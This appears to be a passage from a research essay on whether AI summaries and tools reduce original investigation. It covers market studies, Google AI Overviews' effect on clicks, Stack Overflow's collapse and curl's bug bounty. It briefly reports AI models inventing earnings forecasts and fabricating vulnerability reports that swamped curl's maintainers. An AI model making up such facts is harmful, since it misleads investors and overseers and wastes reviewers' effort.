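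Cheap data could also reduce investigation by encouraging investors to trade before careful analysis is finished. *Data abundance and asset price informativeness* (Dugast and Foucault, 2018) models a market in which rough information arrives early and removing its errors takes time. When rough information becomes cheaper, more investors trade on it immediately. Prices then already reflect part of the answer when careful analysts finish, so careful analysis earns less and fewer investors pay for it. Prices can end up less informative. Foucault and Dugast's earlier discussion paper makes an exception for very unreliable rough information. By analogy, an AI-written assessment of a new model that appears within an hour could draw readers away from a three-month audit, but only if they trust the assessment.

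*Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (Dugast and Foucault, 2025), a later paper by the same economists, reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, more data improves the best predictors that investors can find, although it can also make investors search less hard for them. Galanis (2026) notes in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* that prices in this model become more informative overall. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether abundant data helps.

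*Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* (2024) examines forecasts by stock analysts. "Alternative data", such as card payments and satellite images of car parks, mostly helps to predict the near future. As it became available, analysts' short-term forecasts became more informative and their long-term forecasts less so, because analysts shifted their attention to short-term questions, which had become easier to answer. If AI evaluators do the same, easily obtained automated scores for this month's models could draw effort away from slower work, such as studying how a system behaves after a year of use, even if the total amount of testing did not fall.

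### ChatGPT outages

ChatGPT sometimes stops working for a few hours without warning, which lets researchers compare trading in the same shares with and without it. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) were among the first to do this, in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, they found eight major outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting about two hours on average. Trading volume fell by roughly 10%. The fall began about 30 minutes into an outage, so investors were probably using ChatGPT to research trades rather than to place them. Volume fell more for companies with fresh news, and more among institutions than among individual investors.

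Trades also moved prices less during the outages. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign of less informed trading, because orders from better-informed traders tend to move prices more. They found that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run.

This is good evidence that AI helps investors process information, because ChatGPT in 2023 could explain an earnings release but couldn't gather first-hand evidence by, for example, visiting a supplier. It is not evidence about whether AI crowds out first-hand research, because crowding out takes longer than an outage. If an investment firm had closed its research team because AI made the work less profitable, it would not rehire the team during a two-hour outage.

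*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied retail investors during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024, comparing five-minute periods within each outage with the same times of day on the previous five trading days. During the outages, retail trading volume fell by 5.6%, investors' opinions about individual companies diverged more, and share prices moved together less. The strongest common movement explained 17% of the variation in returns across the market when ChatGPT was working and 11.4% during outages.

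He also found that trades moved prices 15% less during outages, but he counts this as a benefit because investors can buy and sell more cheaply. To find out whether retail investors with ChatGPT were better informed, he tracked prices after they traded. If investors sell because they know something, the price should fall and stay down. When ChatGPT was available, prices fell for some minutes after heavy retail selling but recovered over the following days, which suggests that many investors had overreacted together. Prices did not reverse in this way after heavy buying. The overreaction was weaker for companies with more recent news, perhaps because ChatGPT had more material and gave more varied answers.

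The studies by Cheng and colleagues and by He contradict each other less than they seem to, because they cover different investors. Cheng and colleagues cover all investors and find the larger effect among institutions, while He covers only retail investors in shares that they trade heavily. Neither study had data on what anyone asked ChatGPT.

*Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a broader design by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic, who examine outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March 2023 and November 2025. Simultaneous outages at several providers are useful because investors can't simply switch to another model. The design measures how share prices react to published news, so it also concerns how investors process information.

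### Better reading of public documents

*When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift*, an article from the University at Buffalo School of Management, describes research by Aghbabali, Chung and Huh. They scored companies by how much useful insight an AI system could draw from their filings for non-expert readers. After ChatGPT's release, informed trading declined in companies with high scores. The article, which an AI system wrote and a staff member edited, doesn't give the size of the decline. Retail investors also traded more alike, which fits He's results.

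This can be reconciled with Cheng and colleagues' finding that informed trading was lower when ChatGPT was unavailable, because measures of informed trading capture an advantage over other traders. If only some investors use AI to read a filing, they gain an advantage and informed trading rises. Once nearly everyone can read the filing equally well, that advantage disappears. Informed trading can therefore fall while the average investor learns more, and neither result measures how many new facts investors found.

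Gains from shared AI tools may also run out. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which AI makes trades better informed but also makes traders' errors more alike. In its data, prices adjusted more slowly during ChatGPT outages. Companies more exposed to ChatGPT gained more efficiency after its launch, but the gains peaked about ten and a half months later, around October 2023.

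Processing public information is still valuable. Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, asked 12 versions of OpenAI's models from 2021 to 2025 to rate the prospects of about 7,000 US companies, using only what the models had learned from public text before their training ended. The ratings predicted share returns over the next month, so prices did not yet fully reflect public text. The effect was stronger for companies that many analysts follow. Lehner and Lopez-Lira conclude that investors were aware of these companies but found it too much work to combine information scattered across many documents. Published reports on AI systems may likewise support conclusions that nobody has drawn yet, and finding them would require no new tests.

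### Companies that disclose less

The clearest sign that AI reduces the supply of information comes from companies' own forecasts. In *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and colleagues studied voluntary forecasts of earnings and other measures by US managers. They compared companies followed by analysts with technical training, who are more likely to use AI, with companies without such analysts. After ChatGPT's launch, the first group issued 19.8% fewer forecasts relative to the sample average. The two groups had followed similar trends before the launch, and the gap opened one quarter after it.

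The explanation depends on AI's mistakes. Investors who notice that a company has published no forecast may suspect bad news. An AI system might instead present unrelated material as the company's forecast, so investors who rely on it become less suspicious. Bertomeu and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 about forecasts 10,000 times, and it invented forecasts more often for companies that had withheld theirs. Investors who know about such errors also trust real forecasts less, so managers gain less by publishing them. The decline in forecasts was larger among companies with foreign operations, which are more complex and easier for an AI system to misread.

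AI errors discourage the source from publishing here, whereas in the audience model of news they protect producers by sending readers back to the source. Today's models make fewer such mistakes than ChatGPT 3.5 did, so the discouraging effect may have weakened.

Investors processed forecasts faster after the launch, but prices did not become detectably more informative overall. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the drop in the number of forecasts may have offset the benefit of faster processing, though they warn that the study period was short, ending in 2023. They also had to infer AI use from analysts' education, and ChatGPT may have affected companies with technical analysts in other ways.

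The managers in this study already knew the facts and chose not to share them, so the study measures disclosure rather than information gathering. The closest parallel in AI oversight is a developer deciding whether to publish its own test results. The study provides little evidence about whether an outside evaluator would stop testing.

### Analysts with more material

Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied analysts, whose job is to investigate companies. In December 2023 the financial data provider FactSet added an AI tool, Mercury, to its service at no extra charge. Xue and colleagues compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that cited other providers, using 46,853 report-company pairs from January 2022 to October 2024.

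Reports that cited FactSet drew on 26% more sources after the change. They also covered 24% more topics, used 21% more analytical methods and appeared sooner after earnings announcements. But their forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts. This decline was concentrated among analysts who followed complicated sets of companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. It was weak or absent among analysts with lighter workloads.

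The analysts apparently had more evidence than they could weigh properly, rather than poorer evidence. When Xue and colleagues trained a statistical model to forecast earnings from the same material, its accuracy did not fall. They could see which analysts cited FactSet but couldn't confirm which ones used Mercury. However, reports that cited Bloomberg and other rival providers showed no similar change.

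These analysts found more sources but did not necessarily discover more. The biggest increases were in charts, industry topics and forecasting methods, which are easier to produce using a database with an AI assistant. There is no evidence in the results that analysts used the time they saved to call suppliers or visit factories. An AI auditor with a similar tool might write a longer report from the same published tests, and the client might wrongly assume that the longer report contained new evidence.

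### New facts in markets with AI traders

Shimao separates processing from discovery explicitly. Every investor in the model sees the same public record and also has a private clue. AI helps investors extract more from the public record. In the simplest version of the model, an investor's trades respond to the clue by

response = β / (γ × v)

Here β is how much the clue changes the expected payoff, γ is the investor's risk aversion and *v* is the uncertainty that remains.

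Suppose that, given the public record, an investor's uncertainty about a company's condition has a variance of 1, and that the clue's error and the unpredictable part of the payoff each have a variance of 1 too. Then β is 0.5 and *v* is 1.5, so with a risk aversion of 1 the response is 0.33. If AI extracts enough from the public record to halve the variance for the company's condition, β falls to 0.33 and *v* to 1.33, so the response falls to 0.25. The investor knows more but trades a quarter less on the clue, and so reveals less of it through the price.

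In a calculated example of a whole market, the precision with which prices convey new information fell by 16% after advanced AI arrived and investors retrained their models on the new prices. Much of the additional loss from retraining came from investors who had not bought the advanced AI. The next table shows how wider use of advanced AI changed what observers could learn from prices, both in calculated markets and in markets where Shimao let neural networks learn to trade.

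| Effect of wider AI use | Calculated market | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| What the price adds for observers with advanced tools | −13% | −6.8% |
| What the price adds for observers with limited tools | +36% | +12.4% |
| Benefit of upgrading to better AI | −56% | −44% |

Observers with limited tools gain because prices reflect analysis they couldn't do themselves. Observers with advanced tools can do that analysis, so prices are useful to them mainly as a source of new facts, and prices contain fewer of those.

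The clues in this model are free, so new information disappears from prices even though nobody has cut back on research. If investors had to pay for clues, they would probably buy fewer. Using the 1980 model's reasoning, and ignoring what the investor could learn from the price, the most the investor in the example above would pay for the clue falls by about 59%.

Real data support parts of this account. Across 58,807 quarterly observations of US companies, adding current market information reduced a simple forecasting model's errors by 0.60% and a richer model's by 0.14%. Shimao also gave two OpenAI models the same financial information about 50 cases and a hypothetical private estimate of the company's next earnings. When past share returns were included, the newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, adjusted its forecast about 6% less in response to the private estimate than GPT-5.2 did. Neither test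 shows that AI has made actual share prices less informative about new facts.

An overseer could react similarly. A regulator whose AI system has read every published report on a model may give less weight to an employee's tip. That is sensible if the reports cover its subject well, but a mistake if every report omits the same fault and the AI system's confident answers hide the omission.

Even after someone makes a discovery, the market price may not reflect it. Galanis gave three AI agents separate pieces of information that together settled a yes-or-no question, and let them trade a contract on the answer. In the two easier versions, the median market gave the right answer a probability of almost 1. The figure was 0.73 in a harder version and 0.5 in the hardest. The harder versions required each agent to work out what the others had inferred from earlier trades. More capable models, tested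 in April 2026, did better in all but the hardest version, where their markets more often stayed near 0.5 instead of giving the wrong answer a high probability. Newer models may succeed in the hardest version too.

The agents could also post public messages, but these didn't improve the results. In 99% of the markets, the messages were on average much shorter than the agents' private notes and differed from them in content. Agents who profit from what they know have a reason to keep it to themselves.

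Human markets have a similar weakness. Galanis cites an analysis by Page and Siemroth (2021) of 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of traders' private information. Traders in all these experiments received their information for free, so the experiments test how well markets aggregate information, not whether anyone would pay to investigate.

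### Earnings dates and hidden faults

Many facts that investors discover would have come out anyway. Strong orders at a supplier will show up in the next earnings report, so an investor who learns of them early has what Hirshleifer called foreknowledge. When algorithms reduce the information in prices a month before an announcement, the market loses up to a month of early warning. A fault in an AI model has no announcement date, so the same percentage fall in investigation could do far more harm in AI oversight than in the stock market.

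Earnings dates also let economists detect the loss, because they can compare what prices anticipated with what companies later announced. AI oversight has no equivalent record. A partial substitute would be the share of serious AI faults made public each year that an outside evaluator had reported before the developer disclosed them or an incident exposed them. A fall in that share from 30 in 50 to 15 in 50 as AI summaries spread would suggest that outside investigation was weakening, unless developers had become quicker to disclose faults. This measure would still miss faults that nobody had found.

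## Evidence from news sites and open knowledge sites

Share prices roughly indicate what investors knew, but not who investigated. On news sites and open knowledge sites, researchers can count visits, questions and articles directly. The worry about AI aggregation on these sites is that if an AI system answers a reader's question, the reader won't visit the source, and the source will earn less money or recognition and so produce less first-hand work.

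The evidence for lost visits is strong, but no study has yet shown that lost visits to news sites have led to fewer original investigations. Contributions have clearly collapsed on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions for free.

### An experiment on Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that usually appear above the links on a search results page. Agarwal and Sen (2026) measured their effect on visits to other websites in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Chrome on a desktop computer. In January and February 2026, a browser extension recorded each participant's searches and clicks for up to two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 randomly chosen participants. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the ordinary results up to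 fill the gap. Over 95% of participants in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

PPC Land, a trade news site, gives figures from the June 2026 revision of the paper, which covers 68,089 searches by these two groups. About 41% of the searches triggered an AI Overview, or would have if the extension hadn't removed it. The table shows what happened after those searches.

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
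|---|---|---|
| Clicks on unpaid links to other websites, per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches without such a click | 73% | 54% |

Agarwal and Sen's revised estimates are a 39.8% fall in clicks and a 34.5% rise in searches without a click, slightly higher than the 38% and 33% in their April draft. When a search triggered no Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, so the extension probably didn't change their behaviour. People who saw Overviews didn't search more often, so extra searches didn't make up for the lost clicks.

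Publishers' overall loss is smaller than 39.8% because most searches had no Overview. Across all searches, the April draft reports 0.64 clicks per search without Overviews and 0.52 with them, a fall of about 19%. In the audience model, this would raise λ, the share of readers' time that the intermediary keeps, by less than 19 points, because many readers reach publishers without using Google.

The effect also depended on what people were looking for. PPC Land reports a large fall in clicks for informational searches, which made up 71% of the total, but no clear effect for searches for a particular website or for something to buy. An official who asks Google what tests have found about a chatbot is making an informational search, but one who types the title of an AISI report probably wants the report itself and will still click.

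The Overviews also seem to reduce clicks more among people who are comfortable with AI tools. In the April draft, hiding the Overviews raised clicks by 0.28 per search among these participants and by 0.15 among the rest. If more people become comfortable with AI, publishers may lose more visits even if the summaries don't improve.

Participants who saw Overviews were no more satisfied with Google than those who didn't, and rated the quality of information and the ease of finding it about the same. This weakens the argument that readers gained enough to outweigh the publishers' loss, although the summaries may have saved people a few seconds or given them a more accurate answer without their noticing. Google has said that people who click after seeing an Overview are more valuable visitors, but Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long visitors stayed on the websites or how quickly they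 left.

The extension sent the remaining 295 participants to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Those who kept using it clicked 0.36 outside links per search, compared with 0.53 for people using ordinary Google. Many others removed the extension or bypassed it, so the two groups were no longer comparable. Those who stayed were also much less satisfied, which suggests that in early 2026 many people did not yet want a chatbot in place of a results page.

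Earlier evidence pointed the same way but was harder to interpret because users were not randomly assigned to see AI summaries. Fortune (2025) reported Pew Research Center data showing that 8% of users who saw an AI summary clicked on a traditional link, half the rate among those who saw none. Google may show summaries mainly for questions that need only a short answer, in which case people would have clicked less anyway.

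### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measured the loss of search visits to one large source, the English Wikipedia. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until 2025. Americans account for about 40% of visits to the English Wikipedia, so the paper compared search visits to about 500,000 English articles with search visits to their German versions, and repeated the comparison with about 531,000 French ones.

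By the end of 2024, search visits to the English articles had fallen by 5.45% relative to the German versions and 4.82% relative to the French. That is about 100 million fewer visits a month. These declines are much smaller than in the experiment, partly because most readers were outside the United States and Google showed Overviews for only some searches. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their search visits fell by about 13%.

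This evidence is weaker than the experiment, because something else may have affected English readers in the same months. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that their result held as long as unrelated drift between the languages after May 2024 was no more than 35% to 40% of the largest monthly change before then. With more drift, the data would no longer rule out an effect of zero.

Wikipedia carries no advertising, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a site with advertising would lose between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month from a fall of this size. With fewer readers, Wikipedia's volunteers could lose motivation, since earlier research suggests that a larger audience encourages them to write and maintain articles. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did not measure whether volunteers wrote less. They cite Lyu and colleagues (2025), who found that after ChatGPT's launch, popular recent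 articles lost more readers if they resembled ChatGPT's output. The study found weaker evidence that people also edited those articles less.

Some sources may gain from being cited in AI summaries. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that more people commented in Reddit communities after Google's Overviews began to feature them. Overviews often cite both Reddit and Wikipedia, but Reddit rarely tops the ordinary search results, while Wikipedia already ranked near the top of many searches and so had more visits to lose. An obscure evaluator might, like Reddit, gain readers from a citation.

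### Why a complete answer differs from a link

Publishers also complained about earlier aggregators, which collected headlines and links, but most evidence suggests that those aggregators brought them readers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite Chiou and Tucker (2017), who found that other publishers received fewer visits while Google News carried no Associated Press articles. Spanish publishers also lost visits when Google closed its Spanish news service, according to Calzada and Gil (2020) and Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021).

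A list of headlines helps people find articles but can't replace them. Someone who reads "AI model beats Britain's hardest hacking test" must click to learn how many runs succeeded or whether the safeguards were on. An AI assistant can give the number of successful runs, explain what a cyber range is and answer a follow-up question, after which the reader may have no reason to visit AISI's website.

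AI answers can contain links too, but few people follow them. In the experiment, links inside the Overviews drew about 8% of all clicks.

### How publishers responded

Publishers can ask AI companies not to copy their pages by listing the companies' crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) in a public file on their website. Zhao and Berman studied 30 large news sites, including CNN, the BBC and the *New York Times*, in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2026, first circulated in December 2025). About three quarters blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, mostly from mid-2023 on. Zhao and Berman compared the traffic of sites that had just blocked AI crawlers with that of sites that hadn't yet or never did.

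Within six weeks, blocking had reduced visits by about 7%. Visits from a panel of households fell by a similar amount, so the drop was probably not just a loss of crawler traffic. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned publishers less often if they blocked crawlers, and that fewer people then thought of visiting those publishers' websites. If so, chatbots at the time still worked partly like the old aggregators.

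The result is too uncertain to settle whether blocking is a mistake. Only one of the three sources of traffic data gave a statistically significant result at the 95% level, and after about 20 weeks the estimate was no longer distinguishable from zero. Zhao and Berman found no loss among smaller publishers, which would include most specialist sites. The speed of the fall is also surprising, since chatbots sent publishers few visitors before May 2024.

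Publishers also changed their pages. Zhao and Berman counted the components of web pages before and after ChatGPT's launch, using large retail sites as a comparison. Interactive components, such as buttons and forms, increased by 68% relative to the retailers, and advertising components by 50%. Components that mark articles and sections fell by 31%, although this result was less certain. Zhao and Berman interpret the changes as a move towards richer content that AI can't easily copy. The results for images and video fit this interpretation less well, because their numbers did not clearly grow faster than on retail sites. A count of page components doesn't show whether an article is a months-long investigation or a rewritten press release.

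Hiring data come closer to measuring production. Employers in the sample advertised fewer jobs of all kinds, but editorial postings fell more slowly than others, so their share rose. For example, if a publisher goes from 40 editorial and 60 other vacancies to 36 of each, the editorial share rises from 40% to 50% even though the publisher is advertising fewer editorial jobs. The editorial category also included technical writers and content specialists, few of whom do investigative work.

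Zhao and Berman's main analysis ends in May 2024, just as Google launched AI Overviews. Search traffic to these publishers had been stable until then and fell afterwards. Evidence of what publishers did next comes mainly from individual cases. PPC Land reports that Bauer Media Group decided in April 2026 to close its German digital subsidiary, cutting 160 jobs, and named clicks lost to AI Overviews as one of three causes. Overfishing.org, a non-commercial reference site, closed after 21 years. These cases show that lost visits can contribute to a website's closure, but they do not show how much original reporting disappeared or whether other outlets replaced it.

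### What original reporting earns and what it is worth

News outlets copied each other's stories long before AI. In *The Production of Information in an Online World* (2020), Julia Cagé, Nicolas Hervé and Marie-Luce Viaud examined everything French news media published online in 2013. For a quarter of news stories, a second outlet published its version within four minutes, often by copying the text. Outlets that produced original material still tended to attract more readers, which offset part of their losses from copying.

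This reward depends on readers being able to find the original and remember who published it. In 2013, both the original and the copy were web pages that readers could share on social media. An AI answer may combine the original with ten copies and cite only one of the copies. The French data therefore show that original reporting can survive fast copying. They don't show that it would survive if readers stopped visiting news sites.

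An investigation can benefit the public far more than it earns its publisher. The Raleigh *News & Observer* spent about $216,500 investigating North Carolina's probation system, and the state then reformed the system. In *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), the economist James Hamilton estimated the first-year benefits at about $62 million, or $287 for each dollar spent, mostly because people on probation committed fewer murders.

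The newspaper could have covered its costs by collecting about 0.35% of that benefit. But the people whose murders were prevented don't know that the reporting saved them, so it doesn't prompt them to subscribe. Hamilton's example is a successful investigation. Many others find nothing or change nothing, so the average return must be lower.

### The collapse of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow used to be the largest public record of programmers' problems and solutions. Someone whose code didn't work would post a question, and other programmers would answer it, often after trying the code themselves. Later visitors could read the exchange for free. Much of the site's content was therefore a by-product of solving one person's problem, as in the learning model.

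ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 gave programmers a private alternative to asking questions on Stack Overflow. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites where ChatGPT was less useful to users. Two served users in Russia and China, who couldn't easily access ChatGPT, and two covered mathematics, which it did badly at the time. Within six months, Stack Overflow's questions and answers had fallen by 25% relative to these sites. Beginners and experts both posted less, and votes per post barely changed, so the site was losing good posts as well as poor ones.

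The decline then accelerated. PPC Land took these totals from the site's public database.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

AI isn't the only cause of the decline. The number of questions peaked in 2014 and was already falling before ChatGPT, and many newcomers found the site's moderators hostile. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, projected the earlier trend forward to account for this. By late 2025, programmers were asking about 80% fewer questions than projected.

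Easy questions disappeared fastest. Han and colleagues used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions about Python, a programming language, by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The fall in easy questions was concentrated in topics the site already covered well, where AI models had plenty of text to learn from. A simpler measure, the number of branches and loops in posted code, rose by only about 5% across 13 languages, so the AI model's labels may overstate the change in difficulty.

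People probably asked fewer advanced questions than the old trend would have produced, even though these made up a larger share of the total. Out of every 100 questions expected under that trend, about 15 would have been advanced. After an 80% fall, 20 questions remain, of which about 11 are advanced. This rough calculation, which applies the Python percentages to all languages, suggests that the public record lost about a quarter of its new advanced questions and nearly all of its new easier ones. Losing the easier ones matters less, since many of them probably had an answer on the site already.

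The people who answered questions changed too. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, followed users for a year before and a year after ChatGPT's launch. People who had mostly answered questions posted fewer answers, although askers accepted a larger share of them. People who had mostly asked questions posted more answers, but these became more like ChatGPT's and askers accepted them less often. If the same happened with reports of faults in AI systems, overseers would receive fewer reports from experienced testers and more weak ones from people using AI, and would need more capacity to check them.

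Stack Overflow is the clearest case of AI reducing the production of shared knowledge. Programmers now post fewer public questions and answers that others can search and correct. This doesn't show that programmers know less, since they still solve their problems and a chatbot may help them do so faster.

### Reporting on AI companies

None of these studies separates reporting on AI companies from other news, so we can only infer how exposed that reporting is. Overseers depend on it for facts that tests can't reveal, such as what staff warned about before a launch or whether a company changed a published figure. For example, Fortune found that OpenAI had altered the hallucination rate in its GPT-6 Astra announcement. That main finding fits into one sentence, which an AI system could repeat in full. Looking it up would be an informational search, the kind for which Overviews cut clicks most.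 People who follow AI news are probably also more comfortable than most with AI tools, and so more likely to settle for the summary.

On Stack Overflow, AI first displaced questions on which much text already existed, so news that nobody has written about yet may have some protection. But once a chatbot can search the web, that protection may last only minutes after a reporter reveals, for example, a new fault in an AI company's safety tests. It lasts longer if readers need the documents or interviews behind the story. A regulator deciding whether to open an inquiry will want to see the evidence and know who vouches for it, while a casual reader may need only the main claim.

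Outlets that depend on advertising and search traffic are the most exposed. If one loses a fifth of its clicks from Google, it will probably drop a six-month investigation of an AI lab before its coverage of product launches.

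## How AI changes the cost of investigating and of checking reports

The same AI system that repeats a reporter's findings can also search documents for the next story or test a chatbot for faults. In the Grossman–Stiglitz model, cheaper investigation makes market prices more informative even if total spending on investigation falls. This is the best reason to doubt that AI will leave overseers short of primary evidence.

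Software security is a good place to test the idea. Outside researchers look for *vulnerabilities*, flaws that attackers could exploit, and report them to the software's maintainers, who check each report and so know how many are real. Many projects pay a *bug bounty*, a reward for each vulnerability they confirm.

### How false reports ended a bounty

The program curl transfers data over the internet, usually as a hidden part of other software. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, regularly publishes figures on the security reports it receives. In *The pressure* (2026), he puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Finding a vulnerability in curl is discovery in Hirshleifer's sense, since the flaw might otherwise stay hidden for years. Stenberg points out in *Approaching zero bugs?* that search tools only find flaws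 that already exist.

The project started its bounty in April 2019 with HackerOne, a company that runs such programs. By January 2026, researchers had found 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and earned over $100,000, or roughly $1,150 per vulnerability. The money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that several software companies support.

In earlier years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in flaws that AI models had made up. Reports that were less obviously invented also got worse, and Stenberg suspected that AI had misled the people who sent them too. Maintainers sometimes needed a long time to show that a report was false.

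A fall of this kind makes a bounty much more expensive, even if the reward stays the same:

cost per confirmed vulnerability = reward + (cost of checking one report ÷ confirmed share)

Suppose that checking a report takes three hours at $100 an hour. If 15% of reports are confirmed, maintainers check an average of 6.7 reports for each real vulnerability. That costs $2,000, and a $1,150 reward brings the total to $3,150. If only 5% are confirmed, they check 20 reports and the total rises to $7,150. If a confirmed vulnerability is worth $5,000 to the project, the bounty stops being worthwhile once the confirmed share drops below about 8%.

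People who send unchecked AI reports bear almost none of the cost of checking them. If one report in a hundred is right, each has an expected reward of $11.50 and might cost $1 to produce, while the maintainers spend $300 checking it. Before AI, a convincing report took hours to write, so few people would have bothered for a 1% chance of payment.

Stenberg ended the bounty on January 31, 2026 to remove the incentive to send made-up reports. Researchers with real findings also lost the reward, because a maintainer has to check a report before anyone can reliably tell whether it is real.

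Money probably wasn't the only cause of the flood of reports to curl. According to HackerOne's figures, reports to curl rose sharply over the year, while reports to Ruby, Rails and Node.js, which also paid bounties, changed little or fell slightly. Soon afterwards, the Node.js team received more low-quality reports over the winter holidays than it could handle, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). The team began to require a minimum reputation score on HackerOne, and from February 19 newcomers without a score had to contact it another way. Other people's fabricated reports have therefore made reporting less convenient for first-time researchers with real findings.

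Some bounty programs continue even though false reports are easy to produce. GitHub (2026), which hosts much of the world's software code, added a similar reputation requirement in July but still pays the public between $250 and $10,000 per vulnerability. A company can check more false reports than a small team like curl's can.

AI also produced good reports during curl's worst year. In October of that year, Stenberg (2025) reported in *Daniel's week* that the security tools ZeroPath and AISLE had listed 809 potential issues. About 15% of these, or roughly 120, led to confirmed problems that the project fixed, though not all of them were vulnerabilities. The people behind these tools worked with the maintainers and kept doing so afterwards, unlike people who submit a chatbot's answer in the hope of a reward.

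### More reports without a reward

Reports dropped in February 2026 but rose to record levels from March, even though one would expect the lack of payment to reduce real findings as well as false ones. By late April, Stenberg put the confirmed share at 15% to 16%, slightly above its 2024 level. By late May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate.

The table applies these proportions to a starting point of 100 reports in 2024. It assumes three hours to check each report, and another ten hours to fix each confirmed vulnerability, trace when it entered the code and write a public warning.

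| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 15 | 450 |
| 2025 | 225 | 11 | 785 |
| Spring 2026 | 450 | 68 | 2,030 |

On these estimates, with the false reports of 2025, maintainers had about three quarters more work than in 2024 and got a quarter fewer real findings. With the better reports of 2026, both the work and the number of real findings were four and a half times their 2024 levels. Many of the remaining reports were useful too. Stenberg estimates in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that about 43% of reports earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs, which don't threaten security but may still need fixing.

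Researchers kept working without pay partly because the work had become easier. A good report includes a *reproducer*, a small program that triggers the flaw, proving that it exists. Writing one used to be difficult, but Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two.

Researchers also had other rewards. The June release of curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities, which Stenberg called a record for the project. AISLE advertised that it had found six of them, more than any other security organization. AI companies also paid for some of the searching. Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week*, reported that an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits had spent a week on curl's code in cooperation with OpenAI and found 22 issues. The project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

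Such rewards might also support some investigation of AI systems. A firm that sells AI security tools gains publicity from finding a fault in a famous chatbot if reports of the fault name the firm. The chatbot's developer has much less reason to pay for that publicity.

Published findings also led to new ones. Whenever curl announces vulnerabilities and their fixes, people feed the announcements into AI models to look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code. They are processing public information, like an investor who uses AI to read company filings, but they end up with facts nobody knew before. Free access to earlier findings makes the next investigation easier here, which counts against crowding out.

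Ending the reward may not be what made the reports better, because AI models improved during the same months and curl changed its reporting platform twice. In an informal poll, developers from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had noticed the same trend. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, Kara Sprague, chief executive of HackerOne, whose business is running bounties, also saw better AI-assisted reports. Better models therefore probably explain much of the improvement.

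### Too many real findings

By May 2026 Stenberg was spending almost every working day on security reports. The project accepted none in July so that its maintainers could rest. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's scanning tool to find one of the worst curl flaws in years, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. That release fixed 22 vulnerabilities.

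On October 26 the project began handling minor vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders could help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them, but says the team saw no way to avoid it.

Few of the companies that use curl pay for its checking capacity. In May, Stenberg asked more of them to buy support contracts, which would pay for extra developers. Existing customers kept their support during the July break, so a worried company could have bought a contract for the same protection, but no new customers signed up. Stenberg concludes that commercial users weren't worried. Free riding may also explain why none signed up.

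The Internet Bug Bounty stopped accepting new submissions on March 27, 2026. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* puts its total awards at over $1.5 million. The fund gave 80% of each reward to the person who found the bug and 20% to the project's maintainers. HackerOne (2026), which runs the fund, explained that AI had expanded bug discovery and changed the balance between findings and projects' capacity to fix them.

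The fund paid only for vulnerabilities that maintainers had already confirmed, fixed and made public, so false reports can't directly explain this pause. Each additional real finding cost the fund money, although HackerOne didn't give that as a reason. Node.js, which had relied on the fund and had no budget of its own for rewards, announced in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* that it would still accept reports but no longer pay for them.

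AI oversight could face the same shortage. Suppose a regulator has five engineers who can each check two reports of AI faults a week. If AI lets outside testers send 40 real reports a week, the regulator still checks only 10. The backlog grows by 30 a week, and the most dangerous fault may be anywhere in it. The regulator has more primary evidence but isn't much better informed unless it can tell which reports to read first.

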